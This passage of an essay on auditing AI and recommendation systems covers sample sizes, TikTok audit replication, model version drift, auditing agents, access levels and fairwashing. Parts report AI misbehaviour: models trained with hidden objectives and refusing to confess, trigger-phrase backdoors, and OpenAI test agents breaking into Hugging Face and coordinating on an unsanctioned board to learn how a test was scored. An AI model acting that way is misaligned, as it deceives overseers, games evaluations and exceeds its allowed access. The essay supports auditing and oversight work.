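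Even there, one user can do the work for many. On Bluesky, one person can build a feed that thousands subscribe to. Two of PILOT's seven users also valued being able to ignore the controls. One of them said she often used social media to relax and would not want to deal with settings then.

Objections can also move some of the work back to the company if someone reviews them together. If thousands of people reverse the same default or appeal the same kind of suspension, a regulator has grounds to ask the company why it has not changed the rule. Auditors required by the Digital Services Act could request records of these objections, since platforms must give them all relevant data. If nobody reviews the objections together, a company can settle complaints one at a time while the system keeps producing them, as Facebook did with the Native American names.

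## Whether audits can keep up with the number and pace of systems

Complaints from users can help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor still has to measure what is happening there. Most published audits cover one system and take weeks or months, and the system may change before the results appear. If every audit were done this way, auditors would fall further behind with each new release. Automation has made some parts of the work much faster, but other parts are almost as slow as before.

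### What makes a good audit slow

An auditor first has to design the test, and little of that work carries over from one kind of system to another. An audit of hiring software needs comparable applicants, while an audit of a video feed needs accounts that behave like viewers and a way to decide what each video is about.

In an audit of a video platform, somebody may have to judge what each video is about, for example whether it spreads false claims about vaccines. A hiring tool's output doesn't need this step because it is already a yes or a no. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* relied on hashtags instead of labelling the videos, because labelling would have taken far more effort.

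Audits also need people with different skills. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) needed machine learning researchers and engineers who could keep automated accounts running. They also attended four workshops with ethics and legal experts, where participants identified 36 possible ethical risks.

Such people are scarce. Krywko notes that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit of a frontier model, so newcomers have no agreed method to learn. If Chiodo is right that an audit team must match the development team role for role, the number of auditors must grow about as fast as the number of developers.

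### How many cases an audit needs

Even a simple comparison can take a lot of data. An auditor may want to know whether a hiring tool selects two groups of applicants at different rates. If both rates are near p and the auditor wants to detect a gap of d, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. The 15.7 comes from two choices about error. The auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap that does not exist, which corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, and wants an 80 percent chance of finding a real gap of size d, which adds another 0.84. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The term p(1 − p) measures how much individual yes-or-no decisions vary.

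For a tool that selects about 30 percent of applicants, p(1 − p) is 0.21. To detect a gap of 5 percentage points, the auditor needs 15.7 × 0.21 / 0.05², or about 1,320 cases per group. Detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 8,240 cases per group, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

With twelve groups, such as men and women from each of six ethnic groups, and four releases a year, the 5-point audit needs about 63,000 cases a year and the 2-point audit almost 400,000. These figures are low because they don't account for the chance findings that come with many comparisons. If the auditor compares eleven groups with the twelfth and applies a standard correction, the 5-point audit needs about 2,270 cases per group, or 109,000 a year.

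How hard it is to get enough cases depends on where they come from. An auditor who can invent applicants has little trouble getting enough. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sent 248,400 requests to language models for a single study. Pairing applicants, as in the earlier housing example, reduces the number needed. But an auditor who relies on records of real applicants has to wait for people to apply. If a group makes up 2 percent of applicants, an employer needs 66,000 applications to get 1,320 from that group, and few employers receive that many between releases of a system. More access to the system can sometimes reduce the number of queries needed, but it does not increase the number of real applicants.

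### Too many groups to check

The twelve groups also leave out most combinations of traits. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the population is evenly split by race and gender, the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race. An auditor who checks race and gender separately finds no gap, although the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" and note that it can happen by accident.

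Two yes-or-no traits give four groups, which an auditor can easily check. But each added trait doubles the number of groups, so 18 traits give 262,144. Kearns and colleagues use a measure that gives less weight to gaps in very small groups. The number of cases needed then grows roughly in line with the number of traits, not the number of groups, so data is not the main obstacle.

The obstacle is computing time. Searching for a group that the classifier treats differently amounts to searching for a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from people's protected traits. If a rule such as "Black and female" predicts decisions better than guessing, the people it picks out have a different selection rate from everyone else. Computer scientists call this problem "weak agnostic learning". It is "agnostic" because a perfect rule may not exist, and "weak" because a small improvement on guessing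 is enough.

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a system for mistreated groups is equivalent to a learning problem that earlier research had shown to be hard in the worst case, even for rules that just list a few traits. An auditor therefore should not expect a fast method that is guaranteed to find a mistreated group whenever one exists.

The result is less discouraging in practice, because common methods such as logistic regression often succeed on learning problems that are hard in the worst case. The same proof means that an auditor can use these methods to search for mistreated groups. Kearns and colleagues did this successfully with 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. However, failing to find a mistreated group this way does not prove that none exists.

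An auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the "group" of people it got wrong. Someone has to decide which groups matter, and that choice is partly legal and political.

The problem also arises with real software. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often equalised results for each trait separately but left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

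### Repeating an audit of TikTok

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes in unusual detail how much work it takes to repeat an audit. Eight researchers at a Slovak institute tried to reproduce two studies, from 2022 and 2024, of how TikTok's "For You" feed adapts to a user. The attempt took about nine person-months over five months.

The original studies caused some of the delay. One team had published its code without describing the database, so the researchers had to reconstruct it. The other had linked to a code repository that nobody could open. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch each video. One team had also trained its accounts on a sports event that had long since finished.

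TikTok caused the other difficulties. It changed the structure of its web pages several times during the project and used different structures in different countries. About one item in four was now an advert and one in twenty a livestream, far more than before, and the software had to handle both. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there.

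Each test compared a new control account with one that differed in only one way, such as liking certain videos. Both accounts went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, which were about a day apart.

To measure random variation, the researchers first had both accounts behave identically. The two feeds were only 10 percent similar by hashtag, compared with 35 percent in the 2022 study. When identical accounts differ more by chance, auditors need more data to detect the effect of a trait.

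The main findings had changed too. In the earlier studies, following an account influenced the feed most, and watching a video had about as much effect as liking it. In early 2025, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier studies had also found little extra effect from watching more than 75 percent of a video, but in early 2025 an account that played videos four times got a much more personalised feed. If that is right, just lingering on harmful videos can draw people towards them.

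But TikTok's algorithm may not have changed as much as these results suggest. The researchers used data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. For most accounts, the records listed the videos watched but not the likes or follows, which may be why following seemed to have no effect in the web version. One of the original studies was also flawed because its accounts could spend less time on the videos they were meant to like than on the others.

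The results also depended on how similarity was measured. By a strict measure, feeds in different countries mostly had about a tenth as much in common as feeds in the same country. By a looser one, feeds were around 65 percent similar between countries and 80 to 90 percent similar within the same country.

Chance is a less likely explanation, since the researchers repeated some tests with new accounts soon afterwards and reached the same conclusions. But the earlier teams had not published the videos their accounts were shown, so nobody can apply the new measures to the old feeds to find out how much TikTok itself had changed.

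If each repeat took nine person-months, running one every three months would occupy three people full-time to answer one question about one platform. The next repeat should take less work because the researchers have published their code and data, but only until TikTok changes its pages again.

### When an audit expires

TikTok's auditors know that the company controls the feed, but a firm that buys a hiring tool may not know that the language model behind it has changed. New York City's law on hiring tools lets an employer rely on a bias audit for up to a year. Facchini argues that an audit of a model served by an outside provider can become outdated much sooner, because the provider decides when to change the model.

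To test this, Facchini had language models play an investor. Each model read a pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied, with the name signalling gender and origin. There were 216 profiles, each used 25 times, so one run took 5,400 requests.

Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. By then the providers had retired two of them, and a hosting company had withdrawn another from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, and Facchini sent it the same prompts again.

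Facchini found that GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and that a 0.30 standard deviation preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. These changes were at least four times as large as those over a further five weeks, which makes random variation a less likely cause.

Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed significantly (p = 0.005), but none had changed significantly on its own after Facchini allowed for the number of tests and the small sample of 36 names. The 2025 responses also have no record of which model produced them. The evidence that a model changed while its name stayed the same is therefore only suggestive.

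The evidence about replaced models is stronger. Every model favoured elite founders in every run of this pitch, so the bias persisted after the models that Facchini first audited were replaced. But all four successors differed from their predecessors in their overall pattern of preferences.

DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders with elite degrees 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,400 more. Its successor funded founders with elite degrees 33 percentage points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,400 more. An investor who monitored only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. Facchini claims only that an old measurement of the preference for elite degrees no longer describes the model in use, not that the preference is unfair.

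Providers do not have to give much warning. Facchini read the public documents of six companies and found that they promised between zero and six months' notice, none of it guaranteed by contract. OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice for models of the kind tested, but each gave three. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, which a firm using the model might never read.

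Facchini proposes repeating the audit whenever the model changes and labelling every response with the version that produced it. Auditors could also test a provider's successive models as a group. This would give better evidence of whether a bias persists but, as DeepSeek shows, would not reveal how large the bias is in the current model. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids most of the problem because it decides when the model changes.

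### Cheap alarms for change

Auditors who cannot count on being warned when a system changes need another way to detect it. Even providers can miss changes in how their systems perform. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone detected the faults, even though they affected 16 percent of requests to one model at their peak. One project ran standard benchmarks on five commercial models to track changes, but stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

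Newer methods cost far less because they detect changes in a model without trying to measure its quality. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token (a word or part of a word) and look at the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. This detects changes as small as one step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, but only some providers disclose the probabilities.

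*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its output. At its least random setting, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

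To find such prompts, the researchers send many short ones three times each and keep those that get different answers. They then sample each of these 50 times as a reference. For each later check, they send five of the prompts three times each. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three tries will all give the same one a quarter of the time, so the method averages over several prompts.

The method scored 0.9 on models that the researchers had deliberately altered, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier method that used only outputs scored 0.88, for $67.

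The researchers also checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. At that rate, a typical service would change two or three times a year, but the researchers chose cheap services, and the rate may be different for the most expensive models. One of the changes matched a public notice from Together AI, a hosting company, which had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents a year per service. The researchers found no suitable prompts for roughly a quarter of the 131 services they searched.

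An alarm of this kind shows that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less fair. It also misses any changes a firm makes to its own software around the model. But an auditor can use it to decide when to rerun a saved test, as Facchini recommends. Rerunning a test can be quick; one of Facchini's runs of 5,400 requests took 66 minutes. For decisions that a model makes from text, repeating an audit is no longer the most demanding part. The auditor still has to choose what to test and work out what a changed result means.

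### Language models that label videos and play users

Audits of video platforms are harder to automate. *AutoLike* steers a TikTok feed towards a chosen subject by liking some videos and skipping others, and it uses a language model to judge each one. On 126 videos that the researchers labelled by hand, the model was right 81 percent of the time about whether a video concerned mental health and 78 percent of the time about its mood. In a separate check against hashtags, it often failed to recognise videos about self-harm and some about eating disorders, which auditors who want to protect teenagers would care about most.

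The process was also slow. At 30 seconds a video, 1,000 videos take more than eight hours, and TikTok's bot detection sometimes stopped the program from watching more. The researchers therefore tested a simplified version that could only like or skip, mostly on about 150 videos per experiment.

Pecher and colleagues had better results with a newer model. They used GPT-4.1 to play 68 users and label more than 80,000 videos, which they could not have done by hand. The feeds of accounts interested in US politics soon became 60 to 80 percent political, while climate change videos almost vanished from the feeds of accounts interested in them.

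Before the audit, the researchers tested GPT-4.1 on 350 videos they had labelled themselves. It correctly identified the topic in 95 to 98 percent of videos and the stance on that topic in 90 to 100 percent. But the researchers found these videos through TikTok's search function, and acknowledge that they may have skipped less straightforward ones.

High accuracy can also mislead when the content is rare. If one video in a hundred is about vaccines and the model wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others, about half of the flagged videos will be mistakes. This could matter here because in one set of results GPT-4.1 labelled only 121 of about 10,000 recommended videos as about vaccines. Auditors can deal with this by checking a sample of the flagged videos by hand, which takes much less time than labelling everything.

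The automated audit still required engineering work. The team wrote its own software to control the browser, ran up to 16 accounts at once and updated the program when TikTok changed its pages. It used a paid service to solve the puzzles that websites set to stop bots, and people sometimes had to take over when an account failed to log in. The audit also had to run long enough for TikTok to respond to the accounts, so most of them watched for about an hour a day for 15 days.

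### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent could take over more of the work by choosing its own questions and following up on the answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden faults each, such as flattering users or secretly holding a political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

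The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second model write many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue. It helped much less with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger models may do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use a tool that worked well by itself, or misread the tool's output. A real auditor would also have to find out which of the ten guesses was right.

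Running the agent repeatedly would not solve the problem, because it kept missing the same things. It found an undisclosed concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

Petri, an auditing tool anyone can download, had different strengths. When the agent could read summaries of Petri's tests, it found the deferring habit in 41 runs but the concern for animals in only 37, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9 percent. Petri's ready-made scenarios mostly concern sabotage in high-stakes situations. Shared tools save auditors from designing every test themselves, but auditors who all use the same default scenarios will tend to miss the same faults.

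Agents do much better when they are given the evidence. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI auditors looked for cheating in the logs of other agents that were trying to improve scores on research tasks. Three auditors, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each flagged all five known cases. People who checked 15 reports from the main experiments agreed with every verdict. That is encouraging, but a sample this small is still compatible with an error rate of nearly one in five. For now, agents seem better suited to checking large volumes of records for known kinds of misconduct than to ruling out unknown ones.

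Auditors also have to audit their own AI agents. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know whether an agent that wrote tests had information about current attacks, whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive, and how reliably another agent detected failures. The study recommends that auditors record which version of each agent and prompt they use, and test the agents regularly. Otherwise, they might not be able to tell whether a change in the results came from their own tools or the audited system.

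Recording the version does not keep it available, however. Most auditing agents run on models from the same providers, which retire those models too. Pecher and colleagues labelled their videos with GPT-4.1. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI plans to shut down the version that Facchini tested. After that, anyone who repeats the TikTok audit may have to label the videos with a different model, and would first have to check how far the two models agree.

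## How much access an auditor needs

Rerunning tests shows an auditor only the system's outputs. Many auditors want more, including the model's internals, its training data, the company's own test results and time with the people who built it. Companies reply that this material contains trade secrets and personal data, and that a leaked model could be misused. The companies have some grounds for worry. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, even ordinary API access can be enough to extract a model's training data or to train an imitation of it.

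Companies also benefit when audits stay shallow. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act, Google said there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated. The Reddit dispute showed that Google had a point about code, but an auditor might ask for other things as well.

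### What black-box tests miss

A language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, so an auditor has to choose which ones to try. The tests can reveal a fault but can't prove that there are none. For example, a chatbot trained to give dangerous advice only when a prompt contains a certain phrase will pass every test that leaves the phrase out. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

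An auditor with black-box access also can't test the system's components separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocked its answer. This matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an open-weight model, and found that they also worked on the two closed models. Casper and colleagues count this in favour of white-box methods, but it also means that outsiders can sometimes find failures in a closed model without having its weights.

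Access to a model's internals could in principle also help an auditor rule out a fault. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare answers, while white-box access also allows a check of whether the model's internal activations differ between liberal and conservative users. If nothing in the activations distinguishes the two groups, the model is probably not adjusting its answers. But few models are likely to pass this test, because a model that has just read a user's political views will usually have some trace of them in its activations, whether or not they affect its answers.

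Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material that others had overlooked, some of it related to child abuse. The documents may matter most for accountability, because an internal test report can show that the company knew about a fault and what it did next.

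Cen and Alur defend black-box testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They call it the minimum for an informative audit because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. It also works on any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since an audit may need more than the minimum. The two papers leave open which audits do.

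Casper and colleagues think companies can grant deeper access without letting the weights leave their servers. A company could build an API that runs an auditor's tests on the model and returns only the results, or it could bring auditors into a secure room on its own premises. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could bind AI auditors as they bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues even suggest that employees are a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

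But nobody has yet built an API that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit. Some harmless-looking requests would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so somebody would have to settle disputes over what the auditor may ask for.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues compared how much an audit improves with more access, more data or more computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do each of three audit tasks in place of a human auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it received and how many parameters it had, their measure of computing power.

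A neural network computes its intermediate activations in a series of hidden layers between the input and the answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe used only the answer. Higher levels added the score or probabilities behind the answer, then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers measured the probe's mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the true gaps. For example, if the true gaps in two models are 0.10 and 0.30 and the probe's estimates are 0.14 and 0.24, the errors are 0.04 and 0.06, and their mean is 0.05.

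Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because a black-box auditor can already see the outputs that determine a fairness gap. In paired tests of hiring tools or housing adverts, the auditor's main problem is therefore likely to be getting enough cases.

In the second task, the auditor asks about one applicant, and the company cheats by returning the model's response for another. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar applicant for whom the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The methods in *XAudit*, for example, would fail here because they assume a truthful company.

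The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

With predictions alone, the probe scored 0.50 however many queries it had, because a "yes" alone could belong to any applicant. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The average with full access was therefore only about 0.69. A company that invented false internal values to match the auditor's question would be even harder to catch, although faking several layers consistently is more difficult than changing one answer.

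An outside auditor whose queries look like everyone else's can often avoid this problem without any internals.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and otherwise got that statement right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Its average AUROC depended on both access and the number of transcripts it had learned from:

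| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts thus did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. But the results varied by model. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. On Mistral's model, extra data could make up for the missing layers.

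These high scores depended on testing the probe on the kind of lie it was trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. When models chose a different answer under similar pressure, the probe did no better than chance on two of the three models tested, and more access tended to make it worse. The probe may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie rather than lying in general. An auditor looking for deception in a real product wouldn't know which kind to expect, so 0.67 is probably the better guide.

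Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over these resources. A company that won't open its model might offer more queries instead. That could be a good deal for an auditor measuring a fairness gap, but a bad one for an auditor who suspects the company of swapping answers.

The experiments don't settle the wider dispute. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with five input features, trained on synthetic data, and the third used a benchmark instead of real conversations. A better probe might also do more with the same access. Above all, the experiments tested only one kind of access, reading values from a model's layers. They left out much of what Casper and colleagues wanted: access to training data, documents and staff, and the ability to retrain the model or use its weights to search for attacks.

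### Looking for a hidden objective

The 2025 experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, comes closer to a full audit. Teams searched a language model for an objective that its developers had deliberately trained into it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

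This supports the case for deeper access, but a game with so few teams can't separate the effect of access from that of the teams' skill, or show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. But internals are useful only to an auditor who has good tools for reading them. In the *AuditBench* experiments, the AI agent did best with a tool that used only text.

Deeper access can also change what an auditor sees. In Transluce's experiment, models answered more cautiously when the person asking seemed to work for an AI company. Even a small average effect could hide rare misconduct. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. An auditor inside a company should repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

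### Six days at OpenAI

Companies sometimes grant deep access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Two later inquiries show more clearly where companies limit access.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

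The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. These included which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

Within those limits, the researchers had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the hacking test was scored. Nobody could have established that motive by querying OpenAI's public products.

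But the investigators could not query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but not test what else it might do.

They also depended on OpenAI for the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set. To check it, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. This check is useful for any auditor who receives records from a company, although here the company had supplied both sets.

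The three researchers could not read so much material in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents made errors, some of which the researchers did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. More time might have helped the researchers as much as more data.

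OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR stated that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions, but acknowledged that some of its drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, a worry that any auditor who needs an invitation will have.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

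METR had more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It again took no payment.

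In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

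METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than undisclosed redactions because readers know where the gaps are. But METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

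Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome finding. The company shared a private version of its August risk report with METR for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

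Byrne's request seems reasonable. Anthropic says it is concerned that competitors would learn from the material, but they would see a confidential copy only if somebody leaked it. In Bovens's terms, METR could question Anthropic, but the elected body could not see the answers it wanted to judge.

### What the law lets outsiders do

Researchers who are not invited to audit a system have to study it from outside, and in the United States they long feared prosecution for doing so. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Many websites forbid fake accounts and scraping in their terms of service, so a prosecutor might have argued that a sock puppet audit was a crime.

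Sandvig, Karahalios and other researchers sued the US government over this in 2016. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

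Companies can still use contract law. LinkedIn failed to persuade a court that hiQ, a data firm, had probably breached the Act by scraping public profiles, but in 2022 it won a ruling that hiQ had broken its user agreement. A company can also shut down an auditor's accounts, which ends the audit if the auditor is studying a closed AI model. In 2021, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts through volunteers' browsers.

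Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves the request, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, and if it objects it must propose an alternative. The regulator then decides, whereas Anthropic decided for itself what to withhold.

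This route to internal data opened on October 29, 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The same article requires platforms to let qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit groups, study data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research. X's terms had banned researchers from scraping its public data.

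Article 40 covers only very large platforms and search engines, and only research on systemic risks in the EU. It does not give auditors access to a lender's records or a hiring tool's training data. An inquiry like METR's into Anthropic's internal research would still need the company's consent.

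## Whether explanations reveal harm or hide it

Auditors who cannot inspect a system themselves may still get explanations of it from the company. But those explanations may be inaccurate, or they may be accurate without helping anyone notice a harm.

### Harmless explanations for biased models

LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input affects a model's output by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Many of the altered inputs do not resemble real people. In the loan example, LIME might generate an applicant with a postcode flag of 0.57. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects these artificial applicants and excludes the postcode only when scoring them. LIME's explanation would then give the postcode little weight, even though real applicants from flagged postcodes still lost three points.

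Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that developers can hide a model's bias from both of these explanation methods. They built three models using data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants. Two decided purely on race and the third purely on gender. The researchers then changed each model so that it ignored race and gender on inputs that looked artificial. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP no longer flagged either as important, although the models' decisions on real data were as biased as before.

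A paired test with realistic applications should expose the disguise, because two applicants who differed only in race would still get different decisions. The disguise would fool an auditor who relied on the explanations instead.

A company can also leave its model unchanged and publish a misleading summary of it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as promoting the false impression that a model is fair. It describes a method in which the company searches for a short list of rules that agrees with the model on most decisions but treats the groups more equally, then presents those rules as the explanation.

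An invented example shows why such rules are easy to find. Suppose a model approves 30 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A list of rules reverses three of the men's approvals and four of the women's refusals, so it approves 27 men and 21 women. The rules agree with the model in 193 of 200 cases, or 96.5 percent, but the seven disagreements reduce the gap by more than half, to 6 points.

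Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search by giving each list of rules a score, where lower is better:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × gap between groups + λ × number of rules

A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and λ keeps the list short. On US census data, a model's predictions of who earned a high income had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The best list of rules agreed with the model in 90.8 percent of cases and had a gap of 0.058. On data about reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 0.17 for the model and 0.080 for the rules, but the rules matched only 74.8 percent of the model's decisions, which an auditor might find suspicious.

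Explaining one decision at a time was easier still. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, the researchers found rules that gave the same result as the model and showed no gap among similar people.

In that first paper, the rules fitted slightly less well for people outside the group for whom the researchers had tailored them, which might have helped an auditor detect the deception. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading rules can carry over to new people and even to other models. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice and proposed that auditors instead measure how much unfairness the possible summaries could show. If summaries that match a model equally well have gaps anywhere from 2 to 15 points, a company that presents the one with 2 points has given very little evidence that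 its model is fair.

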